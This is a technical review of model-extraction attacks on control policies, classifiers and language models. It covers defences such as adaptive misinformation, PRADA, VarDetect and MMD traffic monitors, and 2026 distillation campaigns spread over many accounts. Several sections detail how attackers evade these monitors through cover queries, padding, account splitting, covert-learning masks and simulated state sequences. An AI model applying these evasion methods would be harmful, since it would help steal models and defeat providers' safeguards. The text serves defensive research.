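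This is an argument, not an experimental result. Finding the first valid state could be the difficult part. If each of 17 readings has a 30% chance of being valid, it would take nearly 800 million tries on average. Zhuang and colleagues note that attackers might detect the randomness from the variance of the answers, but they didn't test such an attack. Zhuang's dissertation repeats their results and lists attacks that adapt to the target's behaviour as future work.

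An owner could try to hide the difference between true and random answers by adding noise to the true ones. Suppose actions run from −1 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Two true answers to the same state would typically differ by about 0.14, and two random ones by about 0.8. With several motors, an attacker could usually still tell true answers from random ones by repeating the query a few times. Noise strong enough to prevent this would make the controller almost useless.

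### False answers that stay the same

A better remedy is to compute the false action from the query and a secret key. The server could put both through a cryptographic hash function and convert the result into an action. Such a function turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. Sending the same state twice would therefore reveal nothing, provided that the server used the same key for all clients. Varying the alteration with the query is an older idea. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) found that such defences were better at resisting existing attacks on classifiers, but warned that preventing extraction might reduce accuracy.

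However, the attacker could send two slightly different states instead of two identical ones. A policy network of the kind used here is continuous, so a small enough change in the state barely changes the action, whereas a hash function gives unrelated actions for the two states. If the server rounds the readings before hashing them, the attacker only has to make the change a little larger.

Zhuang and colleagues suggest another remedy, also untested. The server would replace an out-of-range state with a random or fixed state inside the range and return the policy's action for that state. Choosing a new random state each time would fail the repetition test. Using one fixed state for all such queries would give the same answer everywhere outside the range, which is just as easy to notice. The replacement would have to change smoothly with the query.

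Stealthy Imitation searches for states where the policy is hard to imitate, and random answers mislead it because they are the hardest to imitate. A simple, smooth false policy would be easy to imitate, so the search might lead back to the real states. The false policy should therefore be at least as complicated as the real one. The server might do this by feeding the real policy a secretly distorted version of the query. It would also have to avoid a sudden jump at the limit of the range, for example by blending from true to false answers just outside it. An owner could test this design against both the original attack and an attacker who compares neighbouring states.

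### False answers for unfamiliar pictures

Image classifiers offer some evidence on false answers that stay the same. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, start from the observation that attackers often lack suitable pictures. Someone copying a dog-breed classifier might query it with photographs of cats. The classifier is usually less confident about such pictures, so its highest class probability, y_max, can indicate how familiar a picture is.

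To make this measure more reliable, they also trained the classifier on a collection of unrelated pictures, for which it had to give every class the same probability. The collection was different from the one the attacker used. They then trained a second classifier to give wrong answers. The server returns a mixture of the two:

answer = (1 − α) × true classifier + α × false classifier,

where α = 1 / (1 + exp(ν(y_max − τ))).

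The threshold τ determines which pictures count as unfamiliar, and ν controls how abruptly the answers change. The formula describes a gradual transition, but Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000, which makes it very sharp. As the confidence rises from half a percentage point below the threshold to half a point above it, the answer goes from more than 99% false to more than 99% true.

"Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation" compares its method with that of Orekondy and colleagues, which perturbs the answers to all queries. The attacker sent 50,000 unrelated pictures to a classifier for 17 kinds of flowers and trained a copy on the answers. Both defences were set so that the owner's classifier was about 91% accurate for honest users, down from 98.2% without a defence. The copy reached 63.6% accuracy under Orekondy and colleagues' method and 14.3% under adaptive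 misinformation, compared with about 6% for guessing. Across the paper's experiments, adaptive misinformation reduced the copy's accuracy by up to 40% while reducing the owner's by less than 0.5%.

Kariyappa and Qureshi attribute the advantage to the false answers being unrelated to the true ones. A perturbed answer still contains part of the original. On two of the datasets, copies made under the older method were still right about half the time, even when the perturbation was heavy enough to make the owner's classifier always wrong.

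The advantage was smaller against an attacker who started with 150 realistic pictures and made more by slightly altering them. When this attacker trained only on the top class of each answer, adaptive misinformation worked about as well as the older method or slightly better. A defence that relies on attackers' queries being unfamiliar is less able to detect them when they resemble legitimate ones.

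### Measuring familiarity for a controller

A controller's confidence is a poor guide to whether a state is familiar. A CartPole policy may give left and right nearly equal probabilities when the pole is upright, even though that is the most ordinary state. Policies that output a motor torque may give no probabilities. The owner would therefore need a separate detector, such as a network trained to recognise states from the training data.

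Such a detector could catch queries that a range check misses. Zhuang and colleagues found that the readings of their simulated robots were strongly correlated. Stealthy Imitation draws the readings independently, so even with the correct ranges, many of its states should be combinations that the robot never produces. Giving false answers to these as well would hinder attackers who know the ranges of the readings but not their correlations. The server would still give true answers to someone with recordings from a real robot, and a stricter test would mislead more of the honest clients.

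### Later attacks on adaptive misinformation

Classifier research has since produced attacks that try to reconstruct the original answers. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes one in which the attacker sends several altered versions of each picture and averages the answers. *QUEEN* (2024) considers adaptive misinformation among other defences, and its attacks include averaging and a generative model trained to turn perturbed answers back into normal ones.

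Averaging should help most when the perturbation varies from one version of a picture to the next. It seems less useful against adaptive misinformation, because an altered cat photograph is still unfamiliar to a dog-breed classifier and will probably get a similar false answer. But if a picture is near the threshold, a small alteration may get the true answer.

An attacker could also try to tell which classifier gave an answer. The true classifier answers only when its confidence is above the threshold, so the attacker might keep only confident answers. Kariyappa and Qureshi propose adjusting the two classifiers' probabilities to make their confidence levels look alike, but they tested neither this attack nor the remedy. They also concede that an attacker with unlimited queries could copy the whole system, including the defence. An attacker with a limited budget would waste most queries on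 false answers, and the owner could block a client who sent so many unfamiliar pictures.

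## Can copying be recognised from one client's queries?

A range check tests each query separately, so it can't catch a copier whose queries are all plausible. A query monitor analyses all the queries a client has sent so far. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a monitor on a control policy. The evidence comes from image classifiers, decision trees and language models, and some of it applies poorly to moving machines.

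### Distances that are too regular

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) built what they believed was the first general detector of neural network copying. The distance between two random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, nearly follows a bell curve, and they expected the distances between an honest client's pictures to do the same. Attackers at the time began with a few real pictures and made thousands more by altering them in steps of a fixed size, so certain distances came up far more often than they would in a bell curve.

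For every new picture, the server does the following:

1. It classifies the picture and measures the distance to the nearest stored picture from the same client that received the same class.
2. It adds this distance to the client's list.
3. It stores the new picture for later comparisons, unless the picture is unusually close to one already stored. The limit is the average distance among the stored pictures minus one standard deviation.
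4. Once the list has more than 100 distances, it drops those more than three standard deviations from the average and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic W from the rest.
5. If W is below a threshold δ, it raises an alarm.

W measures how closely the sorted distances match those expected from a normal distribution. It lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means a poor fit. The table shows how many queries each attack had sent when it triggered the alarm.

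| Attack | Handwritten digits, δ = 0.96 | Road signs, δ = 0.87 | Road signs, δ = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pictures, then points near class boundaries | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 |
| Real pictures, then altered versions | 120 | 430 | 430 |
| Same, with larger alterations towards random classes | 130 | missed | 440 |
| Real pictures, then recoloured versions | not tested | 550 | 440 |
| False alarms | 0% | 0% | 0.1%, without picture sequences |

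Most alarms came soon after the attacker stopped sending real or random pictures. On digits, this was early in the attack but still too late, because a copy trained on the first 100 real pictures already agreed with the original on 83% of test pictures. The full attack of about 100,000 queries raised agreement to 98%.

To measure false alarms, Juuti and colleagues simulated honest clients with about 6,000 queries each, divided the queries into blocks of 50, and counted the blocks with at least one alarm. On road signs, a threshold of 0.90 led to alarms in 0.6% of blocks. Even this low rate can be a nuisance, because it amounts to about 0.7 blocks per client on average.

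Of these simulated clients, the one closest to a control task sent 207 sequences of 30 pictures, each sequence showing one road sign as a car approaches it. Pictures are similar within a sequence but not across sequences, so the distances don't form a bell curve. At δ = 0.94, which the monitor needs to catch all four attacks, this client set off many false alarms. Juuti and colleagues concede that their method may not be reliable in every setting.

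A robot that sends 50 states a second should look even more unusual to PRADA. The earlier state nearest to each new one is usually the one just before it or one from the previous stride, so most distances are tiny and a few are large. An attacker who draws every state independently from the same distribution might pass more easily. In the tests on pictures, clients who sent random pixels counted as honest, and their distances were close to a bell curve. The attack that begins with random pictures went unnoticed until it changed strategy after 5,000 queries. Without careful adjustment, PRADA could flag the robot and accept the attacker.

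### Comparing queries with the training data

PRADA also misses attackers who send real photographs of unrelated things. In *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021) consider this the most powerful attack on classifiers. Their monitor, VarDetect, compares a client's queries with the classifier's training data.

Pixels are a poor basis for this comparison, so VarDetect first reduces each picture to a *latent vector* of 32 numbers, using a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its inputs and rebuild them. Pal and colleagues trained this network on the owner's training pictures and on versions of them mixed with random noise, pushing every component of the latent vectors towards 0 for clean pictures and towards 5 for noisy ones. The owner needs no examples of attacks, because attackers' pictures had latent vectors closer to those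 of the noisy group.

The server then compares the client's last 100 latent vectors with those of the training data, using the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

MMD² = (average similarity within group A) + (average similarity within group B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B).

The similarity of two vectors at distance d is the sum of exp(−d²/2σ²) over several values of σ. If both groups come from the same distribution, the three averages nearly cancel out. If they come from different distributions, vectors resemble their own group more than the other one, and the MMD is larger.

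Pal and colleagues gave attackers a budget of 100,000 queries and blocked them once the MMD exceeded 0.25. The table shows the copy's accuracy without and with this defence.

| Classifier | Random pictures | Real pictures, then altered versions | Unrelated real pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 25% → 8% | 85% → 76% | 81% → 12% |
| Road signs | 69% → 5% | 90% → 54% | 94% → 7% |
| House numbers | 51% → 15% | 71% → 41% | 93% → 16% |

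The attacker who starts with some real pictures keeps much of the benefit, presumably because the most useful answers arrive before the alarm does.

The threshold is hard to set. At 0.25, VarDetect also raised alarms for honest clients whose pictures showed kinds of clothing or road signs missing from the training data. At 0.5, it accepted these clients and still caught all three attacks. At 1.0, it missed unrelated pictures sent to the road-sign and house-number classifiers. A customer whose warehouse has a steeper ramp than the owner's test hall could trigger a false alarm in much the same way as the clients with unfamiliar road signs.

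### Estimating what a client has learned

Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (MLaaS is machine learning as a service), estimate how much of the model a client could rebuild from the answers so far, whatever the client's intentions. Their method works for decision trees, which sort inputs into groups called leaves by testing one feature after another.

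The monitor trains its own tree on the client's queries and answers and tries it on a set of examples from the owner. It measures uncertainty about the right answer by the entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of examples in each class. The tree's *information gain* is the amount by which entropy falls, on average, when the tree sorts the examples into its leaves. The client's extraction status is

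100% × (gain of the client's tree) / (gain of the owner's tree).

Suppose half of the examples call for a push to the left and half for a push to the right, so their entropy is 1 bit. If the owner's tree reduces the entropy to 0.1 bits and the client's tree reduces it to 0.55 bits, the gains are 0.9 and 0.45 bits, and the status is 0.45/0.9, or 50%.

A second version needs less computation. For each leaf of the owner's tree, it stores only the smallest and largest values the client has queried for each feature. It then compares the volume of the resulting box with the volume that the owner's tree assigns to the class. In one test, ten users ran an attack designed for decision trees. After 1,000 queries per user, the highest status of any single user was 28%, and the highest combined status of any group of five was 69%.

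Kesarwani and colleagues didn't measure false alarms. Juuti and colleagues suspect that similar methods raise many of them, because an honest client may also explore much of the input space.

For a neural controller, the owner could train a copy on each client's queries and run it in the owner's simulator to measure the return ratio directly. But ordinary use reveals so much about a controller that every client's status would soon be high, and the result would hardly separate honest clients from copiers. Behzadan and Hsu's largest recording was 5,000 steps, which is 100 seconds of use at 50 steps per second. At that rate, a customer who runs one robot all day receives 4.3 million answers.

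### Windows of language-model traffic

The most recent of these detectors, presented in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026), monitors language models. It also uses the MMD, but compares new traffic with the owner's past traffic instead of the training data. A standard network turns each question into a vector that reflects its meaning. The monitor collects 1,500 questions, calculates the squared MMD between them and each of 20 random batches of past questions, and averages the results.

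Liu and colleagues set the threshold by repeatedly comparing two batches of harmless questions and taking the value that 95% of the comparisons stayed below, so the owner again needs no examples of attacks. Such a threshold should give about 5% false alarms, but they measured 0.3%, probably because the average of 20 comparisons varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold.

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 combinations of attack and normal traffic. The attackers' questions explored medical knowledge, followed the pattern of a reading-comprehension test or came from Wikipedia text. The normal questions came from real chats and standard test sets. They also adapted older methods to the same task, including PRADA and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a question is from the average harmless one, relative to the usual spread.

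| Method | False alarms | Detection, 5% attack queries | Detection, 10% | Detection, 25% | Detection, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

In its original form, PRADA flagged 51.6% of the honest users and 49.0% of the attackers, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart.

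Detection depends heavily on window size. On five of the combinations, with 10% attack queries, the MMD detector caught 4.8% of windows of 100 queries and 93.6% of windows of 1,500.

The past traffic must also be free of the attacker's queries. When 1% of it came from the attacker, detection at a 5% share fell from about 60% to 31%. When 5% did, the monitor flagged 63% of the harmless windows because they no longer resembled the reference. An owner who switches on such a monitor after copying has begun could flag honest clients.

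### States that follow from one another

If someone shuffled the questions within a window, the MMD would stay exactly the same. That makes sense for questions from unrelated people, but a machine's states come in a sequence that obeys the laws of motion. The server also knows which action it sent after the last state, so it can predict the next one. A simple check measures the error

e = ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖,

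where s is the client's last state, a is the action that the server returned, s′ is the state that arrives next, and f is a model of the machine, either from physics or trained on the owner's logs. The owner would first divide each reading's error by its usual size, so that a speed doesn't count for more than an angle just because its numbers are larger.

If a CartPole cart is at 0.10 metres and moving at 0.5 metres per second, then at 50 steps per second it must be at about 0.11 metres in the next state. An attacker who draws the position from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres will land within a centimetre of that position at most 1.6% of the time. If the other three readings are equally hard to hit, all four will fit about once in 15 million tries.

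Honest clients also break the sequence sometimes, such as when an operator restarts the machine, someone bumps into it or the network loses a message. The owner could set the limit so that 1% of honest steps exceed it, and raise an alarm only if at least 10 steps in a window of 100 do. If errors were independent, about one honest window in 13 million would set off the alarm. At 50 steps per second, that is one false alarm per machine in about ten months of continuous running. The owner should expect more than this, because real errors come in clusters. A worn motor or an unusual load, for example, affects many steps in a row. Two machines that share an account would also fail the check, unless the server keeps their queries apart.

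An attack like Stealthy Imitation draws at least 100,000 states per round independently, so a check for plausible movement between consecutive queries would flag almost every step. Sorting the states so that similar ones follow each other wouldn't help much, because among 100,000 states with 11 independent readings, a typical state is still about 1.4 standard deviations from its nearest neighbour. A machine usually moves much less than that in a fiftieth of a second.

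If the tolerance is too generous, an attacker could get around the check more easily by sending states that drift very slowly. Real states change little from step to step, so the drifting states would never be far from the prediction. The tolerance therefore has to be well below the machine's normal movement per step. That is difficult if the client uses action chunking and reports a state only once every 50 steps, because the owner has to predict much further ahead. With camera images, the owner would have to predict a compressed version of the next image, perhaps a latent vector like VarDetect's.

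### How an attacker passes the check

An attacker with a simulator can send a state, apply the server's action in the simulator and send the resulting state. If the simulator is accurate, the prediction errors are as small as an honest client's. Chen and colleagues already ran their target this way. An attacker who has bought the real machine doesn't need a simulator, because the machine itself produces consistent states. Old recordings of the machine also work, at least if the policy always gives the same action for the same state. The server could recognise an exact replay, but the attacker can disguise it with a little sensor noise.

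The check makes DAgger queries, which are valuable to an attacker, easier to spot. In DAgger, the copy's action determines the next state, so that state deviates from the prediction whenever the copy's action differs noticeably from the server's. But the attacker can work around this by placing the simulated machine in a state that the copy reached and letting the original control it for 100 steps. Only the first step of each run, or about 1% of steps, fails the check, and it resembles a restart. The attacker still learns how the original recovers from the copy's mistakes.

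The check could be a serious obstacle for attackers who have no machine, simulator or recordings. Because the server returns only actions, these attackers would have to guess the laws of motion without ever seeing two consecutive states.

### Cover queries and patience

Attackers can also hide artificial queries among natural ones. Juuti and colleagues calculated that an attacker who knows PRADA's method and threshold could restore the bell curve it checks for by adding 3 to 10 times as many queries as the attack itself needs, depending on the attack. This is a lower limit, because they calculated only the distances between queries and did not make pictures to match. When they tried to make such pictures by adding noise, the pictures either failed to evade detection or took thousands of attempts each.

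Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect by mixing attack queries with real pictures at a fixed rate. On the clothing classifier, the monitor caught attackers who sent 15 attack queries per 100 but missed those who sent 5. An attacker at the lower rate has to send 20 queries in total for each attack query.

For control policies, counting the cover queries as overhead is misleading, because their answers are themselves good training data. Suppose an attacker hides artificial queries in a real machine's traffic, and the 5 million that produced a 98% copy of Hopper make up 5% of the total. At 50 queries per second, sending them takes 23 days. In that time, the machine's own states yield 95 million correct pairs, so the attacker could have skipped the artificial queries. Similarly, Shafran et al. (2024) found in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that, for classifiers, access to data like the original's matters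 more than the method of choosing queries.

An attacker can't evade PRADA or VarDetect just by sending queries more slowly, because both count queries regardless of the time between them. Slowing down does help against a monitor that pools the traffic of many clients, since the attacker then contributes a smaller share of each window. Spreading the queries over many accounts helps in a similar way.

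The last option is to make the queries more natural. When Liu and colleagues had an attacker choose questions that resembled normal traffic, detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to between 70% and 78%, but the copy's accuracy also fell, from 76% to 67%. With control policies, the attacker would probably avoid this trade-off, because the closer Stealthy Imitation's queries come to the real states, the better its copy and the harder the queries are to tell from honest traffic.

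A monitor is therefore most likely to detect such an attack at the start. The first round fills more than 60 windows of 1,500 queries, all drawn from a crude guess. Even later, comparing whole states, for example with the MMD, should show that the readings lack the correlations found in a real robot.

### What theory rules out

Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, examines whether any monitor of this kind can be guaranteed to work. An *observational* defence tries to detect copying from the distribution of a client's queries. It is *complete* if honest clients can use the model freely, and *sound* if it catches attackers before they can reconstruct the model. Karchmer proves that, if a common cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient observational defence with a basic form of completeness can be sound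 for models that a reasonably small decision tree can represent.

This assumption concerns a problem called *learning parity with noise*. Someone has a secret string of bits and gives out random strings, each with an extra bit showing whether the random string and the secret have an even or odd number of ones in common. If all the extra bits were correct, solving a system of linear equations would quickly reveal the secret. But some are wrong, and nobody knows an efficient method that copes with the errors. Karchmer's theorem assumes that even methods allowed a very long time, though somewhat less than exponential, will fail.

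Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, had already shown how an attacker can use this puzzle to disguise queries. The simplest case is a model that itself computes such an even-or-odd answer, f(x), from a hidden string. To learn f(q) without revealing q, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Send random inputs and keep the answers.
2. Secretly choose some of these inputs, add them up bit by bit (with 1 + 1 = 0), and flip a few bits of the sum. The result is a mask, m.
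3. Send q + m instead of q.
4. Add up the known answers for the chosen inputs and subtract the total from the new answer.

For these models, the answer to a sum is the sum of the answers, so step 4 leaves f(q), except when the flipped bits or errors in the answers interfere. The monitor receives q + m, which it can't efficiently distinguish from a random input without solving the puzzle. With decision trees, the attacker can't decode each answer separately but can reconstruct the model from the whole set. Canetti and Karchmer remark that this raises doubts about query monitors, including PRADA and extraction warnings.

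The disguise works only where random inputs look normal. Canetti and Karchmer assume inputs made of independent, evenly distributed bits. Karchmer extends the technique to some other distributions with independent components, but only for functions that depend on very few of the inputs. A walking robot's states depend on each other, as do the readings within each state, and a check against the laws of motion would reject random-looking queries. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that monitoring a controller must fail.

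Karchmer also argues that a monitor can offer provable security, but the argument applies only to models that are hard to learn from honest clients' queries. Control policies generally don't meet this condition, because behaviour cloning works on recordings of ordinary operation.

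## What if the attacker spreads the queries over many accounts?

A monitor that checks one client at a time needs enough suspicious queries from that client to detect an attack. An attacker who divides the work among fifty accounts, each with an ordinary number of queries, may never send enough from any one of them. The evidence on this problem comes from language models, not control policies. Language model providers reported several such campaigns in 2026, and one researcher has tested in detail whether a provider could find the accounts from their queries alone.

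### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their own models on answers from its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies collected over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. They used proxy services, which resell access to models and replace every banned account with a new one. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with unrelated requests from other customers.

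Unlike normal prompts, these were numerous, repetitive and concentrated on a few skills such as coding. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests at coordinated times. Anthropic used IP addresses, request metadata (technical details sent with each request) and reports from other companies to find out who was behind the campaigns. It has since built tools to detect coordinated accounts, shared technical indicators with other AI companies and the authorities, and tightened the checks on education, security research and startup accounts, which attackers exploited most often.

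Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes a later, larger campaign of 151 million exchanges between May and July to the Chinese company Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, around 800 per account. Every request contained the same added prompt, which made Claude write out its reasoning. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

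Other campaigns relayed real people's requests. Moonshot's customers believed they were using its own model, Kimi, but Moonshot forwarded some of their requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Over ten days, it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, about six per account per day. DeepSeek relayed requests from selected users of coding tools. Xiaomi saved its users' sessions and replayed them to Claude.

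Anthropic describes its detection methods only in general terms. It looks for metadata and irregular activity typical of proxy services and uses classifiers designed to recognise extraction. It tries to trace a whole network to one organisation instead of banning accounts one by one. When it is confident that requests belong to a campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. It can also require suspicious users to verify their identity.

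Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. The attackers wanted Gemini's full reasoning, which it normally only summarises, in languages other than English. Google's systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. Google also has defences that can make a student model worse. The report doesn't say how many accounts were involved, so the attackers may not have spread the prompts over several accounts.

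In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) jointly warned that Chinese companies were copying American models on a large scale. The attackers spread their requests over the model makers' own services, cloud platforms and resellers, some of which automatically obscure the user's metadata. If a provider blocks one route, software switches to another. A single provider therefore sees only part of a campaign, often without the details that would link the accounts. The attackers also check the quality of the answers for signs of countermeasures, and these checks could reveal some of the output perturbations that owners use.

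### Finding accounts that move together

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) built a monitor for cases where metadata no longer helps and the provider has only the text of the queries. Khilar tested it on WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, counting each anonymised internet address as one account. After developing the monitor on about one million user messages from 56 weeks, Khilar froze the design and evaluated it once on 17 later weeks not used in development.

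Khilar replaced some of each week's ordinary accounts with 50 colluding ones. Together they sent about 1,640 queries a week, or 33 each, so none of them was unusually busy. In the simplest campaign, all the queries came from MetaMathQA, a dataset of generated mathematics problems. An alarm counted as a detection only if the monitor raised none for the same accounts and week without the campaign.

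The most robust version of the monitor works as follows:

1. The monitor turns every query into a vector, as Liu and colleagues do, and combines each account's vectors into a fingerprint of the topics it asked about that week.
2. It subtracts the fingerprint expected from ordinary traffic in the previous four weeks and rescales the result, so that popular topics don't make an account look unusual. It then subtracts the average over all accounts, which removes trends that everyone follows. This leaves the account's own deviation, yₐ.
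3. For every pair of accounts a and b, it calculates the similarity yₐ·y_b / (‖yₐ‖ ‖y_b‖). This is 1 if both deviate in the same direction and around 0 if their deviations are unrelated. It ignores each account's similarity to itself.
4. It looks for accounts that are similar to one another, by giving each account a weight and choosing the weights that make the weighted sum of all similarities as large as possible. The fewest accounts that carry half of the total weight become the suspected group.
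5. It scores the group by how strongly its queries concentrate on a broad topic, compared with how many are near-duplicates. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds 99% of the scores from past weeks.

An earlier version did not divide by ‖yₐ‖ ‖y_b‖ and included each account's similarity to itself. An attacker could defeat it by *padding*, or mixing ordinary queries into every account. Suppose the deviation of an account that asks only about mathematics has length 10. If half of its queries become ordinary chat, the length drops to about 5, and the product for two such accounts drops from 100 to 25. A student who asks only about chemistry might have a deviation of length 15 and resemble no one else, yet the account's similarity to itself would contribute 225 and could dominate the search. Dividing by the lengths leaves only the directions, which padding changes much less.

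### Standing out from ordinary groups

A monitor that looks for coordinated accounts will always find some, even when there is no attack. Before a homework deadline, hundreds of students ask about the same problems, and a company's scripts may send nearly identical prompts from several accounts. An attacker's group triggers an alarm only if it scores higher than almost all of the most distinctive ordinary groups from past weeks. Khilar calls this limit the *benign-coordination barrier*, and the provider can measure it without having seen an attack.

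The barrier's height also changes over time. Khilar compared the strongest common pattern among real accounts with the strongest one left after shuffling the queries between accounts. During the development weeks, the real pattern was 1.14 times as strong as the shuffled one, so users were barely more coordinated than chance would produce. In the later weeks, the ratio was 2.22.

If ordinary users sometimes behave exactly like the campaign, no test can reliably tell them apart. Let π be the probability that a group of ordinary users with the same query distribution as the campaign appears in a given week, and let α be the highest false-alarm rate the provider will accept. Then, for any test,

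detection rate ≤ α / π.

A week with the campaign looks exactly like an ordinary week in which the matching group appears, so the test must raise an alarm equally often in both. Every alarm in an ordinary week is false, and the matching group appears in a share π of ordinary weeks, so the detection rate can be at most α/π. If the false-alarm rate is capped at α = 1% and a matching group appears in one week out of five, the provider can detect the campaign in at most 5% of the weeks in which it runs. If a matching group appears every week, the limit is 1%, which is no better than raising alarms at random.

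A campaign that differs slightly from ordinary traffic is only harder to detect, because the provider can add up evidence over time. If the provider accepts a probability α of ever raising a false alarm, the best test needs on average about

ln(1/α) / D weeks,

where D measures how much evidence one week provides. It is the average logarithm of how much likelier the week's score is with a campaign than without one. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the campaign raises them by one standard deviation. Then D = 0.5, and with α = 1% detection takes about 9 weeks. If the attacker hides well enough to halve the increase, D falls to a quarter of its value and detection takes 37 weeks.

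The formula assumes that the campaign continues, that scores are independent from week to week and that the provider knows both distributions. Khilar describes a practical version for a provider who doesn't know the distribution of the campaign's scores. This version limits how much evidence a single week can add, so even an obvious campaign takes about three weeks to detect.

### What the monitor caught

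The table shows how often three versions of the monitor detected each campaign in the 17 later weeks. The last version scores up to 20 groups instead of one and keeps the highest score.

| Queries from the 50 accounts | Size and direction | Direction only | Direction only, several groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics dataset | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Half mathematics dataset, half real chat | 0% | 57% | 0% |
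| Real chat, with more mathematics than usual | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Random real chat | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| False alarms | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

The direction-only version was the only one of the three that still detected padded campaigns. It caught 50% to 57% of them in three repetitions, 89% with a different network for turning queries into vectors, and 96% when it covered every account with at least five queries in the week. Scoring several groups did worse because an ordinary week then also has up to 20 chances to produce a high score, which raises the threshold.

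Monitors that checked each account separately caught at most 1% of campaigns in the development weeks. Khilar also tried the traffic-window test by Liu and colleagues, which compares all recent queries with past traffic. It detected 60% of the mathematics campaigns but raised false alarms in 11.6% of weeks, although Khilar had set the false-alarm rate to 1%. Liu and colleagues had measured a rate of only 0.3%, but they had split the same sets of normal queries into reference and test data, whereas Khilar's traffic changed from week to week. Even Khilar's own methods raised false alarms in 12% of later weeks when their thresholds were set using only early weeks.

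Detection rates also depend on the subject of the campaign. In the development weeks, the size-and-direction version caught 62% of campaigns that used a dataset of programming tasks but only 1% of those that used Alpaca, a dataset of instructions on many subjects. Alpaca's queries are too varied to stand out from ordinary chat. Khilar had expected the score to detect machine-generated questions, but the monitor caught campaigns of human-written mathematics questions even more often. It flags accounts that share an unusual topic, whatever their purpose, including those of legitimate customers who test a model from several accounts.

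An alarm identifies only some of the attacker's accounts. When the size-and-direction version raised an alarm in the development weeks, at least 94% of the accounts it flagged were colluding, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of all the colluders. An attacker could also choose which accounts get flagged. When Khilar gave the most distinctive queries to five accounts, the monitor flagged those five and none of the other 45. Against the same tactic, the direction-only version still flagged about half of the other accounts.

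### What hiding costs the attacker

Avoiding detection helps the attacker only if the copy still learns something. For each campaign, Khilar trained a small language model on the questions and answers the attacker would have collected. The answers came from the datasets and from recorded ChatGPT replies. Before training, the model solved 3.5% of a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows how many percentage points it gained.

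| Campaign | 1,000 queries | 3,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics dataset | 7.5 | 10.4 | 15.9 |
| Half mathematics dataset, half real chat | 3.9 | 7.6 | 12.1 |

The student learned nothing useful for the test from the real chat, so a padded campaign worked about as well as an unpadded one half its size.

Going undetected altogether reduced the student's gains more. The hardest campaign to detect uses real users' questions, with a higher share of useful ones than usual. When half of the queries were real chat questions about mathematics, the student gained only 2.2 points from 3,000 queries. Khilar then had a language model rewrite mathematics problems in the style of real users, but only 7.9% of the results passed a classifier as real. By selecting and repeating the most natural ones, Khilar built a campaign that evaded every detector and gained 4.4 points. This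 was 42% of the 10.4 points gained from the mathematics dataset, the highest share for any undetected campaign.

These attackers didn't have enough questions that were both useful and natural. A more capable model might write more of them, since Khilar used one with only 1.5 billion parameters. The 42% also comes from one small student, two training runs and a test of 400 problems, so the whole gain of 4.4 points is about 18 problems.

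Padding the queries to hide the useful ones made no measurable difference when the student already had most of the skill. This student, another small model, gained 9.8 points from 100 mathematics questions and no more from 900, probably because it only had to learn the expected form of the answers. An attacker with 50 accounts would need just two useful queries from each to reach 100.

Even a quick alarm may come too late. A simple campaign usually triggered its first alarm after a week, but by then the first student had already gained 8.8 points from the campaign's 1,640 queries, more than half of what it gained from 10,000. Checking every week also makes a false alarm more likely over time. In a quarter of the 16-week runs without a campaign, at least one week triggered an alarm.

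### Small shares and slow starts

In these experiments, the attacker controlled between 14% and 50% of the monitored accounts. A large provider may have 100,000 active accounts, of which 50 colluding accounts would make up 0.05%. Khilar found no usable detector when the attacker's share was 2.5% or less, because every method either missed the campaigns or raised too many false alarms.

To study larger populations, Khilar combined accounts from different weeks and kept the campaign the same. As the attacker's share fell from 20% to 0.5%, the detection rate of the size-and-direction version fell from 100% to zero. The attacker's accounts would still have scored above the threshold if the monitor had examined them as a group, but it picked other accounts. Scoring several groups detected 93% to 100% of unpadded campaigns among up to 10,000 accounts, but with thresholds chosen using knowledge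 of the test data. With thresholds that a provider could set in practice, the false-alarm rate was at least 5%.

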